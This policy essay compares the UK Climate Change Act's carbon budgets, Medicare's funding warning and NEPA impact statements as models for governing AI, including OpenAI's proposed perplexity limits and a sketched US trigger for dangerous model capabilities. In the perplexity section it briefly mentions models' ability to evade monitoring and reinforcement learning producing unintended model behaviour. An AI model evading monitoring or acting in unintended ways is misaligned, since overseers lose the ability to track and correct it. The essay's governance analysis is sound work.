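A more immediate opportunity is the next Future Trends Report, which the government must publish by May 2027. The last one came out in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Public Services Boards must refer to the trends report when they assess the well-being of their areas, and their next assessments are due in the same month. Unless the government publishes early, the boards will have to rely on the 2021 report when they consider how AI may affect local jobs and services.

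## The UK Climate Change Act and its carbon budgets

Welsh public bodies write their own objectives, so an auditor or a judge can rarely say that one has failed to meet them. The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 instead holds ministers to a numerical cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and they must explain any cap that differs from their independent advisers' recommendation. Judges have twice ruled under the Act that the government's plan for staying under the cap was unlawful.

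Two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted the first version of the Act in 2005, according to *Factcheck* (2025), a history by the climate news site Carbon Brief. Labour ministers resisted the idea until the Conservative leader, David Cameron, took it up. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Act and only five Conservatives voted against it. Four countries had framework climate laws that year, and 69 have them now.

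### How the Act works, step by step

Section 1 of the Act requires the energy secretary to ensure that the UK's net emissions in 2050 are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. "Net" means emissions minus what forests and other methods remove from the air. The original target was 80 per cent.

A target for 2050 puts little pressure on a minister in 2030, so section 4 requires five-year "carbon budgets", each a cap on total emissions over the period. The government must set each budget by 30 June of the twelfth year before the period starts, which gives industry time to plan. Because each cap covers five years, a cold winter that increases heating does not by itself put the government in breach.

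The Climate Change Committee, a panel mostly of scientists and economists, recommends the level of each carbon budget. Under section 34 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, it must give reasons for its advice and deliver it at least six months before the deadline for setting the budget. The committee must publish the advice as soon as reasonably practicable.

Section 9 requires the energy secretary to take the Climate Change Committee's advice into account before putting a budget to Parliament. A minister who sets a different level from the one recommended must publish the reasons. The same rule applies to changing the 2050 target, under section 3(6), and to altering a budget that is already law, under section 22(7). A budget becomes law only if Parliament approves it.

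Section 13 requires the energy secretary to prepare policies that the secretary "considers will enable" the government to meet the budgets, and section 14 requires a public report setting out those policies. The Act does not specify what the policies should be.

Every year, normally by 30 June, the committee reports to Parliament on progress and must say whether the government is likely to meet the budgets (section 36). The government can reject every recommendation, but it must respond to the committee's points in writing to Parliament by 15 October (section 37).

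If the country exceeds a carbon budget, section 19 obliges the government to propose ways of making up the excess in later periods. The Act sets no fine, and a bad forecast does not automatically start any legal step, whereas one does under the funding warning for Medicare, the American health programme for older people.

### One full cycle: the seventh carbon budget

The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042, so the deadline for setting it was 30 June 2026. The committee gave its advice in February 2025, ten months earlier than the Act required. It recommended a cap of 535 million tonnes, or about 107 million tonnes a year, which is roughly 87 per cent below the 1990 level. The cap is about 45 per cent lower than the sixth budget's 965 million tonnes. Reaching net zero along this path would cost about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, according to the summary in Climate Change Laws of the World's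 *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026).

Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee, whose MPs scrutinise environmental policy across government, opened an inquiry in September 2025 at the government's invitation. The MPs recommended that the government accept the advised level, in a report that the inquiry's page, UK Parliament's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025), dates to 4 March 2026. The page also lists a letter from the MPs to the energy secretary about data centres and the carbon budget, so the process had come to include AI's demand for electricity.

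Energy secretary Ed Miliband put the draft budget to Parliament on 2 June 2026 at exactly 535 million tonnes. His accompanying statement (Miliband, 2026) cited an impact assessment that compared different levels and found the committee's the best. The government had good arguments for that level, including less exposure to fossil fuel prices. But the department that proposed the budget was also responsible for the assessment, so its conclusion is weaker evidence than the committee's.

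The government responded to the MPs' report on 11 June, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). By then the proposed budget level was already before Parliament. The Commons approved the budget on 24 June by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

The government sets out its plan for meeting a carbon budget after Parliament votes on it. Miliband promised a delivery plan as soon as reasonably practicable after the vote, and said existing policies would provide most of the savings. In the government's press release, *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*, the Climate Change Committee's chair, Nigel Topping, welcomed the decision and added that the government "must make its own pathway".

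### Have governments followed the advice?

Ministers of both main parties have adopted the Climate Change Committee's recommended level for all seven carbon budgets, apart from a dispute over which emissions to count. In 2016 they left international shipping out of the fifth budget, although the committee wanted to include it.

| Budget | Cap, million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Recorded emissions |
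|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 |
| 2023–2027 | 1,950 | Period not over |
| 2028–2032 | 1,725 | |
| 2033–2037 | 965 | |
| 2038–2042 | 535 | |

The first five caps leave out international aviation and shipping, and the last two include them.

Ministers have always matched the committee's advice, so no government has yet had to publish reasons for choosing a different number. The duty to do so may deter ministers from departing from the advice. Or the committee may recommend only what ministers will accept, since section 10 tells it to weigh economic and fiscal circumstances too. The fourth budget gives some support to the first explanation. In 2011 the business secretary, Vince Cable, and the Treasury resisted the recommended level. Cameron, by then prime minister, sided with the committee but scheduled a review for 2014,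 and that review left the budget unchanged.

The 2050 target is the best evidence that the committee's analysis changed the law. In 2018 the government asked the committee whether to tighten the target. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, and the next month Parliament raised the required cut in emissions from 80 per cent to 100 per cent. None of the New Zealand, Finnish or Welsh analyses has such a clearly documented link to a change in the law.

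Ministers follow the committee's advice on policy much less than its advice on carbon budgets. According to Carbon Brief, the government can ignore its policy recommendations and often does, including those on diets and airport expansion. Telling voters to fly less does a minister much more harm at the next election than accepting a cap for 2040.

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, found that politicians of different parties treated the Climate Change Committee as a trusted source of information and cited it in Parliament mostly when arguing for stronger action. Having a shared set of facts probably helped climate policy survive several changes of government. But opposition politicians have an incentive to quote an official critic of the government, so the citations do not show that the committee changed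 anyone's vote.

### How much of the fall in emissions did the Act cause?

The UK met its first three budgets, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. Some of that drop came before 2008, as power stations switched from coal to gas. The financial crisis lowered emissions during the first budget, and the pandemic lowered them during the third.

Accounting rules also helped the UK meet its early carbon budgets. For power stations and factories in the EU's carbon market, these budgets counted the UK's share of the market's permits instead of actual emissions. In 2019 the committee advised the government not to carry the large surplus from the second budget into the third, because the surplus was not the result of policy.

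The clearest success is the end of coal power, which supplied about 40 per cent of British electricity in 2012 and none after the last plant closed in 2024. A domestic carbon price, EU air-quality rules and cheaper wind power all contributed. The Act gave ministers a reason to keep the carbon price and continue supporting wind, but they could have done both without it.

Comparisons between countries suggest that climate laws in general have a real but small effect. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) covers 133 countries and estimates that each new law reduced carbon dioxide per unit of GDP by 0.78 per cent a year in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent a year after that. The estimate covers many kinds of law. Countries that pass such laws may also already be more willing to cut emissions, and the researchers could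 only partly adjust for this.

### What the courts enforced

Campaigners have twice persuaded the High Court that the government's plan for the sixth budget broke the law. In July 2022 a judge found that officials had not told the energy secretary how much each policy would contribute. They had estimated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the required cuts, but left this out of the minister's briefing. The public report also omitted the figures, so Parliament could not check whether the policies would meet the budget. The judge did not require the quantified policies to deliver all of the required cuts.

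The government published a revised plan in March 2023. In May 2024 another judge found it unlawful, chiefly because the energy secretary had assumed that every policy would deliver in full and had not received enough information about the risk that some would fail. The court set a deadline of May 2025 for a third version and later extended it to October because of the general election, according to Carbon Brief. The government published the plan that month.

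The rulings showed that section 13 could be enforced. Welsh campaigners have never won a case under their broader law, and American judges have been reluctant to examine the quality of reports owed to Congress. Under section 13, the judges could ask a narrow question, whether the minister knew enough to conclude that the policies would meet a stated number. But more than three years passed between the first judgment and the third plan. The courts enforced a procedural duty attached to a substantive one, and neither judge ordered the government to cut emissions.

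### Money, repeal and the choices of later voters

Credible policies have lagged behind the caps. In its 2024 progress report, the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. The Act reserves no money to close that gap. Around the time the Commons approved a tighter cap for 2038, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a cut in the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence, according to CIBSE Journal. That spending could have helped meet the new cap.

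The cross-party agreement of 2008 has also broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won power, and offered no replacement. Reform UK, then leading in the polls, had promised to drop net zero. A bill to repeal the Act is now before the Commons (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026). It is a presentation bill, which an individual MP introduces without debate, and such bills rarely become law. A Conservative or Reform government with a majority could easily repeal the Act.

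Supporters of repeal argue partly that the Act takes decisions away from voters. At least two general elections will take place before the seventh budget begins in 2038. The Conservatives said the Act forces governments to introduce particular policies, but Carbon Brief shows that this is wrong. The Act limits total emissions and lets ministers choose how to meet the limit. Cameron had wanted an independent body able to adjust the targets, but Labour refused because it wanted ministers to keep control. A later government can also alter a budget if circumstances have changed significantly, but it must first take advice and publish its reasons.

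A better objection is that MPs vote on a carbon budget before they see the plan for meeting it. Rishi Sunak, as prime minister in 2023, said that Parliament should be able to debate such plans. In June 2026 MPs voted on the seventh budget without having seen its plan, which will affect their constituents' cars and boilers. The impact assessment gave them national costs and benefits, but no list of measures. The government could answer the objection by publishing a draft plan alongside each proposed budget, although it would then have to defend unpopular measures before the vote.

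The committee depends on the governments it advises. Under section 40 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers may fund it in whatever amount and on whatever conditions they choose. They also appoint its members and can direct how it carries out its functions. Section 42(4) stops them from directing the content of its advice, but does not protect its funding or its chair's post. After Lord Deben stepped down as chair in June 2023, the committee worked under an interim chair for about two years. There is no sign that ministers have altered its findings, and it has criticised governments of both parties.

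### Why a tonne is a good unit

The advice, the vote and the court cases all relied on a measure that the people involved accepted, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Scientists can express other gases in the same unit, counting a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments can add up emissions across factories and farms, and outsiders can check the total against fuel sales. Climate models link a quantity of emissions to a range of future temperatures.

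AI has nothing comparable, and the computing-power thresholds in some current rules are a poor substitute. OpenAI proposed another candidate in November 2026.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only pretraining.

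To calculate it, take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

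According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the figures OpenAI published, and its latest models score below 0.8. These figures are losses (the logarithm of perplexity), since perplexity itself cannot go below 1. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

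On 30 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that limits loosen as safety methods improve. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal had a unit, but no equivalent of the Climate Change Act's budgets, its committee or its enforcement through the courts.

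### Where perplexity differs from a tonne

As a unit, perplexity has the advantage of reflecting improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss. It is also more concrete than a company's argument that its model is safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published his company's curve in reply.

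Kaplan nonetheless named three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first.

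OpenAI's graph supports this objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If governments had set a perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's level in 2023, it would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed nearly all of OpenAI's other progress up to late 2025. The limit would have mattered much more from GPT-5.3 on, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

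Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could worsen the score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. It could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether a change in training data or in how the model divides text into tokens was an honest design choice.

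The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic had evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents with its models. Kaplan, like Pachocki, has a commercial interest in which limit the industry adopts, but the scores for OpenAI's models support the first objection whatever his motive.

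Two companies' scores are also hard to compare. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test set. Governments solved a similar problem for climate with common rules for national emissions inventories.

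A common test set would not connect the score to harm. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Climate scientists can say roughly how much warming another billion tonnes of emissions will cause, but no one can say how much more dangerous a model becomes when its loss falls from 0.80 to 0.75, which would also depend on its safeguards and who uses it. There is also no unit for measuring an adequate understanding of model behaviour, the condition for lifting OpenAI's proposed limit.

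Under a cap, companies could also keep discovering better training methods that they aren't allowed to use, then advance very quickly once someone relaxes or breaks the limit. Larsen and colleagues raised this objection but still favoured the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because delay is valuable and governments could improve the standard over time. Their position is sensible if a perplexity limit leads to better rules, but it would be a mistake if companies offered the limit as a substitute for them.

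### What an AI committee would need

The advisory half of the Climate Change Act could work for AI without an agreed unit for measuring risk. A statutory committee could recommend limits and safeguards, and ministers would have to adopt them or publish their reasons for refusing. The committee could also report to Parliament on progress, with ministers required to reply by a fixed date. Budgets set twelve years ahead would make no sense for AI, and even the Act's yearly cycle is slow. The committee would therefore need the power to issue advice between reports, and ministers would need to reply within weeks.

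Lord Holmes of Richmond's private member's bill, which he reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, would create an AI Authority to monitor risks and coordinate regulators. The Authority would be more like a regulator than like the Climate Change Committee, which has influence because ministers have to answer its public advice. Some bills in the US Congress would go further and let the government restrict dangerous models directly.

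The half of the Act that judges enforced is harder to copy for AI. A court could compare a model's score with a legal limit, but a law that told ministers only to keep AI risk acceptably low would give the court little to examine. One answer is to use several measures. Kaplan suggested adding a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes similar figures, including how the company divides its computing power. Several imperfect measures are harder to game than one, but they give a minister more room to pick whichever looks best.

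The Act offers a precedent for revising what a law measures. It left international aviation and shipping out of the early budgets, but section 35 required the committee to advise on including them each time it recommended a new budget. The sixth budget was the first to include them. An AI law could start with perplexity as its measure and require its committee to advise every year on how to include reinforcement learning.

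Access to evidence would matter more for an AI committee than it does for the Climate Change Committee, which can do most of its work from public statistics. The Act lets the Climate Change Committee gather information but not compel companies to supply it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an outside assessor of AI can be limited in the evidence it publishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had unusually close access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that the company had made the cuts, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind the conclusions. An AI committee in the same position would be asking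 ministers and judges to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence. A law could let the committee demand the evidence and show it in confidence to a court or a few security-cleared MPs.

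## Medicare's funding warning

A 2003 US law, unlike Britain's carbon budgets, tied a forecast directly to a duty to legislate. The forecast covers the finances of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. When the projections cross a set threshold, Medicare's trustees issue a warning, the president must send Congress a bill, and Congress must consider it on a fast track. The trustees have issued 16 of these warnings since 2007, and Congress has not passed a law in response to any.

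### How the rule works

Payroll taxes pay for most of Medicare's hospital care (Part A). Patients' premiums cover about a quarter of the cost of doctors and outpatient care (Part B) and prescription drugs (Part D). General revenue, meaning ordinary taxes such as income tax, covers most of the rest. The 2003 law that introduced the warning also created the drug benefit, which would increase Medicare's use of general revenue.

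The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. Every year Medicare's trustees, mostly cabinet-level officials, publish projections for the current fiscal year and the next six.
2. They subtract Medicare's dedicated revenue, chiefly payroll taxes and premiums, from its total spending. If the remainder exceeds 45 per cent of spending in any of the seven years, they must issue a formal finding.
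3. Findings in two successive annual reports make a "Medicare funding warning".
4. The president must send Congress a bill in response within 15 days of submitting the next budget.
5. Party leaders introduce that bill within three days of session, and committees must report a bill, though not necessarily the president's, by 30 June.

If the House has not voted on a qualifying bill by 30 July, any member may, after a further wait, move to bring one to the floor. The motion needs the support of a fifth of the members to proceed and a majority to pass. The Senate has a similar motion, but opponents can still use a filibuster (unlimited debate) to block the bill itself. The law does not require Congress to pass a bill, and no cut or tax rise takes effect if none passes.

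### The first warning in figures

In their 2006 report, the trustees projected that general revenue would pass 45 per cent of spending in 2012. In April 2007 they projected that this would happen in 2013. This second consecutive finding triggered the first warning. The Senate Budget Committee's *The ABC&D's of the Trigger* (2008) puts 2013 spending at $688 billion and dedicated revenue at $377 billion.

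(688 − 377) ÷ 688 = 311 ÷ 688 = 45.2%

Since 45 per cent of $688 billion is $309.6 billion, the programme was over the line by about $1.4 billion.

In February 2008, President George W. Bush's health secretary sent Congress a bill to promote electronic health records, cap malpractice damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and charge people earning more than $82,000 a year higher premiums for drug cover. Medicare's actuaries counted savings only from the premiums, which they expected to lower the 2013 share from 45.1 to 44.9 per cent. The projected savings were $3.2 billion over five years, about 0.1 per cent of Medicare's projected spending of almost $3 trillion. The share would have passed 45 per cent again in 2014. A president could therefore comply fully with the law and leave Medicare's finances almost unchanged.

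The formula also favours raising revenue over cutting spending. Medicare passes the test if dedicated revenue is at least 55 per cent of spending. In a Congressional Research Service example for 2012, spending was $585.0 billion and dedicated revenue was $289.3 billion, which was $32.5 billion short. Raising premiums or payroll taxes closes that gap dollar for dollar. Cutting a dollar of hospital spending closes it by only 55 cents, because required revenue falls by only that much. Cutting a dollar of Part B spending closes it by 30 cents, because premium revenue also falls by 25 cents.

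| Change | Amount needed to reach 45 per cent | Saving in general revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Higher payroll taxes | $32.5 billion | None |
| Higher Part B premiums | $32.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| Lower hospital spending (Part A) | $59.0 billion | None |
| Lower Part B spending | $108.2 billion | About $81 billion |

Medicare's funding warning tests how heavily the program relies on general revenue. Cutting Part B spending would save the most general revenue, but it is the hardest way to avoid the warning. The health policy organisation KFF (2013) calculated that even a one-quarter cut would delay a warning by only two years.

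### How Congress and presidents escaped the duty

The Democrats, who controlled the House in 2008, did not want to vote on Bush's bill. On 24 July, days before the fallback procedure could begin, the House passed a one-sentence resolution that suspended the fast track until the end of that Congress. The vote was 231 to 184, according to the official transcript, the Congressional Record (2008). The House suspended it again in January 2009 for two years. Neither step needed the Senate's agreement or the president's signature, because each chamber controls its own procedure.

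No later House has suspended the fast track, but Congress has still passed nothing under it. In March 2012 two Republicans, Senator Jeff Sessions and Representative Paul Ryan, complained to President Barack Obama that he had not sent the required bill. Ryan could have pursued a bill without waiting for Obama, because he chaired the House Budget Committee, his party controlled the House, and the law required House committees to report a bill whether or not the president had sent one.

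Presidents have also denied that the duty binds them. The Constitution directs the president to recommend to Congress measures that he judges "necessary and expedient", and the executive branch argues that Congress therefore cannot order him to propose a bill. Bush made this objection when he signed the 2003 law, although he later sent a bill. Obama's budget office told Sessions in 2013 that the requirement was "advisory and not binding". The Congressional Research Service doubts the argument, because the law lets the president decide what the bill contains, and no court has accepted the argument in such broad terms. By the Service's count, no president had sent a bill since Bush's as of April 2022.

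The trustees issued no warnings from 2014 to 2017, partly because they expected Obama's 2010 health law to bring in more tax and restrain spending. The warnings resumed in 2018. The Medicare Trustees' *2026 Annual Report of the Boards of Trustees* (2026) contains the ninth warning in a row and projects that general revenue will provide 53.9 per cent of spending by 2050. The president must send Congress another bill within 15 days of submitting the fiscal 2028 budget, which is due in early 2027.

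The forecasts were unreliable. The 2008 and 2009 reports projected that general revenue would pass 45 per cent in 2014, but it did so by the end of 2009, after a recession reduced payroll taxes. Medicare went on paying its bills. When the first warning came out, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare Trustees Release Annual Report* (2007) had explained that a warning did not mean the programme was unable to pay benefits.

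### Was Congress right to refuse?

Groups representing older people opposed the trigger. AARP, the largest, objected to the higher drug premiums, American Medical News (2008) reported. The Congressional Record's index entry on the *Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act* includes statements for the House debate from AARP and the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned in 2007 against solving Medicare's problems by cutting doctors' pay, according to Psychiatric News' *AMA Warns Against Fixing Medicare Through Cuts in Physician Payments*.

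On the other side, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Not Ignore the Medicare Trustees' Warning* urged lawmakers to act. The Health Coalition on Liability and Access, which campaigns for limits on malpractice awards, also supplied a statement for the debate. Support for triggers went beyond conservatives. In 2008, three former directors of the Congressional Budget Office and scholars from several think tanks, including the centrist Brookings Institution, called for a trigger covering Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid.

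The best case for refusing is that the law measured the wrong thing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2007), a think tank that focuses on people with low incomes, pointed out that Congress designed Medicare to draw on general revenue, and that the challenge was the program's total cost, whichever tax paid for it. Raising income tax would help pay for Medicare but would not help it pass the law's test, whereas raising premiums easily would. Representative John Dingell said Bush's proposal "simply shifted costs to patients". KFF found no justification in the law or the accompanying report for the figure of 45 per cent, and the only explanation in the Senate Budget Committee's bulletin was that it was the first round number below half.

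David Dreier, a Republican, replied that the House could have debated at least ten alternatives, for up to an hour each, and accused Democrats of protecting their members from difficult votes (Congressional Record). He had a point, because members could have debated Bush's bill and then voted against it. But the Budget Committee's chairman had to certify that any amendment met the 45 per cent test, so the debate would have excluded the solutions Democrats preferred. Democrats also said they had already dealt with the problem by overriding Bush's veto of another Medicare bill that month, though one of them, citing the Congressional Budget Office, said that law would delay the breach by a year.

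Congress had good reasons to reject the measure but never replaced it with a better one. The trustees still have to issue the warning every year, and both parties have learned that they can ignore it.

### A board whose cuts would take effect by default

The 2010 health law created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which had a stronger design because cuts would take effect if Congress did nothing, whereas the 2003 law had let Congress ignore the warning without consequence. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would compare the projected growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth exceeded the target, the 15-member board had to propose savings, and the health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed a different plan that saved as much. If the board proposed nothing, the secretary had to write the plan.

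The law barred the board from raising premiums, reducing benefits or rationing care, so most of the savings would have come from payments to drug plans, insurers and doctors. The American Medical Association and the drug industry lobbied for repeal. Opponents in both parties also objected to giving unelected officials so much control over spending, especially because the law prevented courts from reviewing how the secretary carried out the cuts. Obama never nominated any members. Spending grew slowly, so the actuary never made the finding that would have required cuts. Congress repealed the board in February 2018 in a large budget act that also raised projected Medicare spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, that increase helped bring forward the date when general revenue would pass 45 per cent.

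Congress repealed the board in an open vote, so the repeal was not capture in the strict sense. The industries that stood to lose money had eight years to campaign against the board, and its defenders had no savings to point to.

An older default, set by a 1997 law, cut doctors' fees automatically when spending on their services grew faster than a target. Fees fell in 2002, but Congress then overrode every scheduled cut until it replaced the formula in 2015. Each postponement made the next scheduled cut larger, until it reached about 21 per cent. The trustees' 2026 report warns that lawmakers may face similar pressure to override today's limits on payments to hospitals.

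### The deadline of 1983

If Congress does nothing, the consequences are harsher for Social Security, the US public pension. Its retirement fund may pay benefits only from its income and reserves and cannot borrow without Congress's permission. By late 1982 the reserves were nearly gone. Congress had temporarily let the fund borrow from the disability and hospital funds, but only enough to pay benefits until the middle of 1983. Without a new law, about 36 million people would have received late or partial payments starting that July.

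A bipartisan commission led by the economist Alan Greenspan reached a deal in January 1983 after a deadlock. Congress passed the reform in March, and President Reagan signed it in April. Republicans accepted earlier payroll tax rises, and Democrats accepted a six-month delay in the annual increase in benefits. Congress also approved a gradual increase in the retirement age from 65 to 67. Unions of federal employees failed to stop a clause that brought new government workers into the system.

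The reform passed because every party to the talks would have been worse off without a law. The fund was actually running out of money, so nobody had to certify a finding and no president could call the deadline advisory. Failing to pass a law would also have harmed voters in every district at once, while the payment board's cuts would have fallen on a few well-organised industries.

Such a deadline forces politicians to act only when it is close, and they can ignore earlier forecasts. According to the Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), the retirement fund will run out in late 2032 and then be able to pay 78 per cent of benefits, and Medicare's hospital fund will run out in 2033 and be able to pay 89 per cent. The hospital fund has failed the trustees' ten-year test of its finances since 2003. Congress has never let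 it run out, but a legislature that waits until the last months has fewer choices and must impose larger changes.

### Designing a trigger for AI

AI risk has no fund that runs out, so a legislature would have to create both the finding and the consequence. In the United States, a trigger might work like this:

1. Congress approves a published list of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help, and sets a success rate for each.
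2. The head of a government testing body certifies that a model has reached one of those rates, after a second team has repeated the test within 30 days.
3. The responsible agency sends Congress its evidence and options within another 30 days, and Congress schedules a vote within 90.
4. From the day of certification, no developer may release a model that reaches that rate until the agency has approved its safeguards. The restriction ends after a year unless Congress renews it.

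The payment board shows how the second step could fail, because a president can disable a new body by leaving it empty. The Medicare trustees are a better model. Four of them serve because of the offices they hold, so the annual report has kept appearing even though both seats for members of the public have been vacant since 2015. But officials whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to certify an unwelcome result. The testing body would also need a legal right of access to companies' private models.

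The threshold in this sketch depends on test results because the Medicare forecasts missed by about five years, even though they used public accounts. However, the trigger responds only once a dangerous ability exists, when the developer may already be using the model internally. Congress could reduce this problem by listing easier tasks that usually come before the dangerous ones, and long-range risk analysis would help choose them. The 45 per cent rule lost support because it used a poor measure, which is another reason not to rely on training compute alone.

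The third step is the weakest. Presidents could claim that a duty to send a bill is advisory, so the sketch requires only evidence and options. A majority in one chamber could cancel the scheduled vote, as the House did in 2008. The original law should therefore contain the restriction, so that the trigger has an effect even if Congress never votes.

That restriction would face the same opposition as the payment board. It would cost a few wealthy companies a great deal, while the benefit to the public would be accidents that didn't happen. The companies would have a strong reason to seek repeal before the first certification. If they failed, Congress could postpone each restriction, as it postponed the cuts to doctors' fees. The 1983 deadline suggests that a default should also burden the government. If the restriction also covered government use of the model, agencies that wanted to use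 it would have a reason to press for approved safeguards. They might instead press for an exemption, most likely on national security grounds, and Congress would have to decide in advance whether to allow one.

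## Environmental impact statements and impact assessments for algorithms

Medicare's trigger takes effect only when a forecast crosses a threshold, whereas an impact assessment makes a public body study the likely effects of a proposal before deciding on it. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) was the first US federal law to use this approach, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. US states, foreign governments and development banks later borrowed the model. Governments have since adapted it to algorithms that help decide who gets a visa, a benefit or a job.

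### When an agency must write a statement

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions", which include an agency's own projects and many of its permits for private ones. The current text, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), provides for three levels of review:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The agency writes no environmental document.
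- An environmental assessment is a short public document for actions whose effects are insignificant or unknown. It either finds no significant impact or concludes that the agency must write a full statement.
- An environmental impact statement is the full study, which an agency owes when it can reasonably foresee a significant effect on the human environment.

About 99 per cent of NEPA reviews stop at the first two levels, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA.

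A full environmental impact statement must describe a project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It must also compare short-term uses of the environment with its long-term productivity, and list any resources the project would irreversibly commit. These last two requirements make NEPA a law about the long term as well as pollution.

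Congress also required impact statements for agencies' "proposals for legislation", which could have tied the analysis to lawmaking and budgets, but the courts read this requirement narrowly. In *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) the Supreme Court held that an agency's budget request was not a proposal for legislation. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to require a statement for the North American Free Trade Agreement, because the president, who is not an agency, would submit it to Congress. NEPA has mostly affected permits, roads and land management.

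### Comments, courts and a herd of deer

An agency announces that it will write a statement, publishes a draft for public comment, and answers the comments in the final version. Opponents who find the final version inadequate can sue, and a court can block the project until the agency corrects the study. Congress never discussed such lawsuits when it debated the NEPA bill, as Bennon and Wilson recount in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), and judges worked out many of the rules themselves.

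The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit on what judges may demand in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had studied a plan for a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, and recommended a resort with room for 8,200 skiers at a time. The state's game department commented that the area's herd of more than 30,000 mule deer could fall by over half. The Forest Service estimated a loss of up to 15 per cent, reported the state's view alongside its own, and decided to issue a permit.

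An appeals court ruled that, before approving the resort, the Forest Service needed a full plan for reducing the harm. If it could not get enough information about the deer, it also had to analyse the worst case. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. It held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost, as long as it had studied and disclosed the loss.

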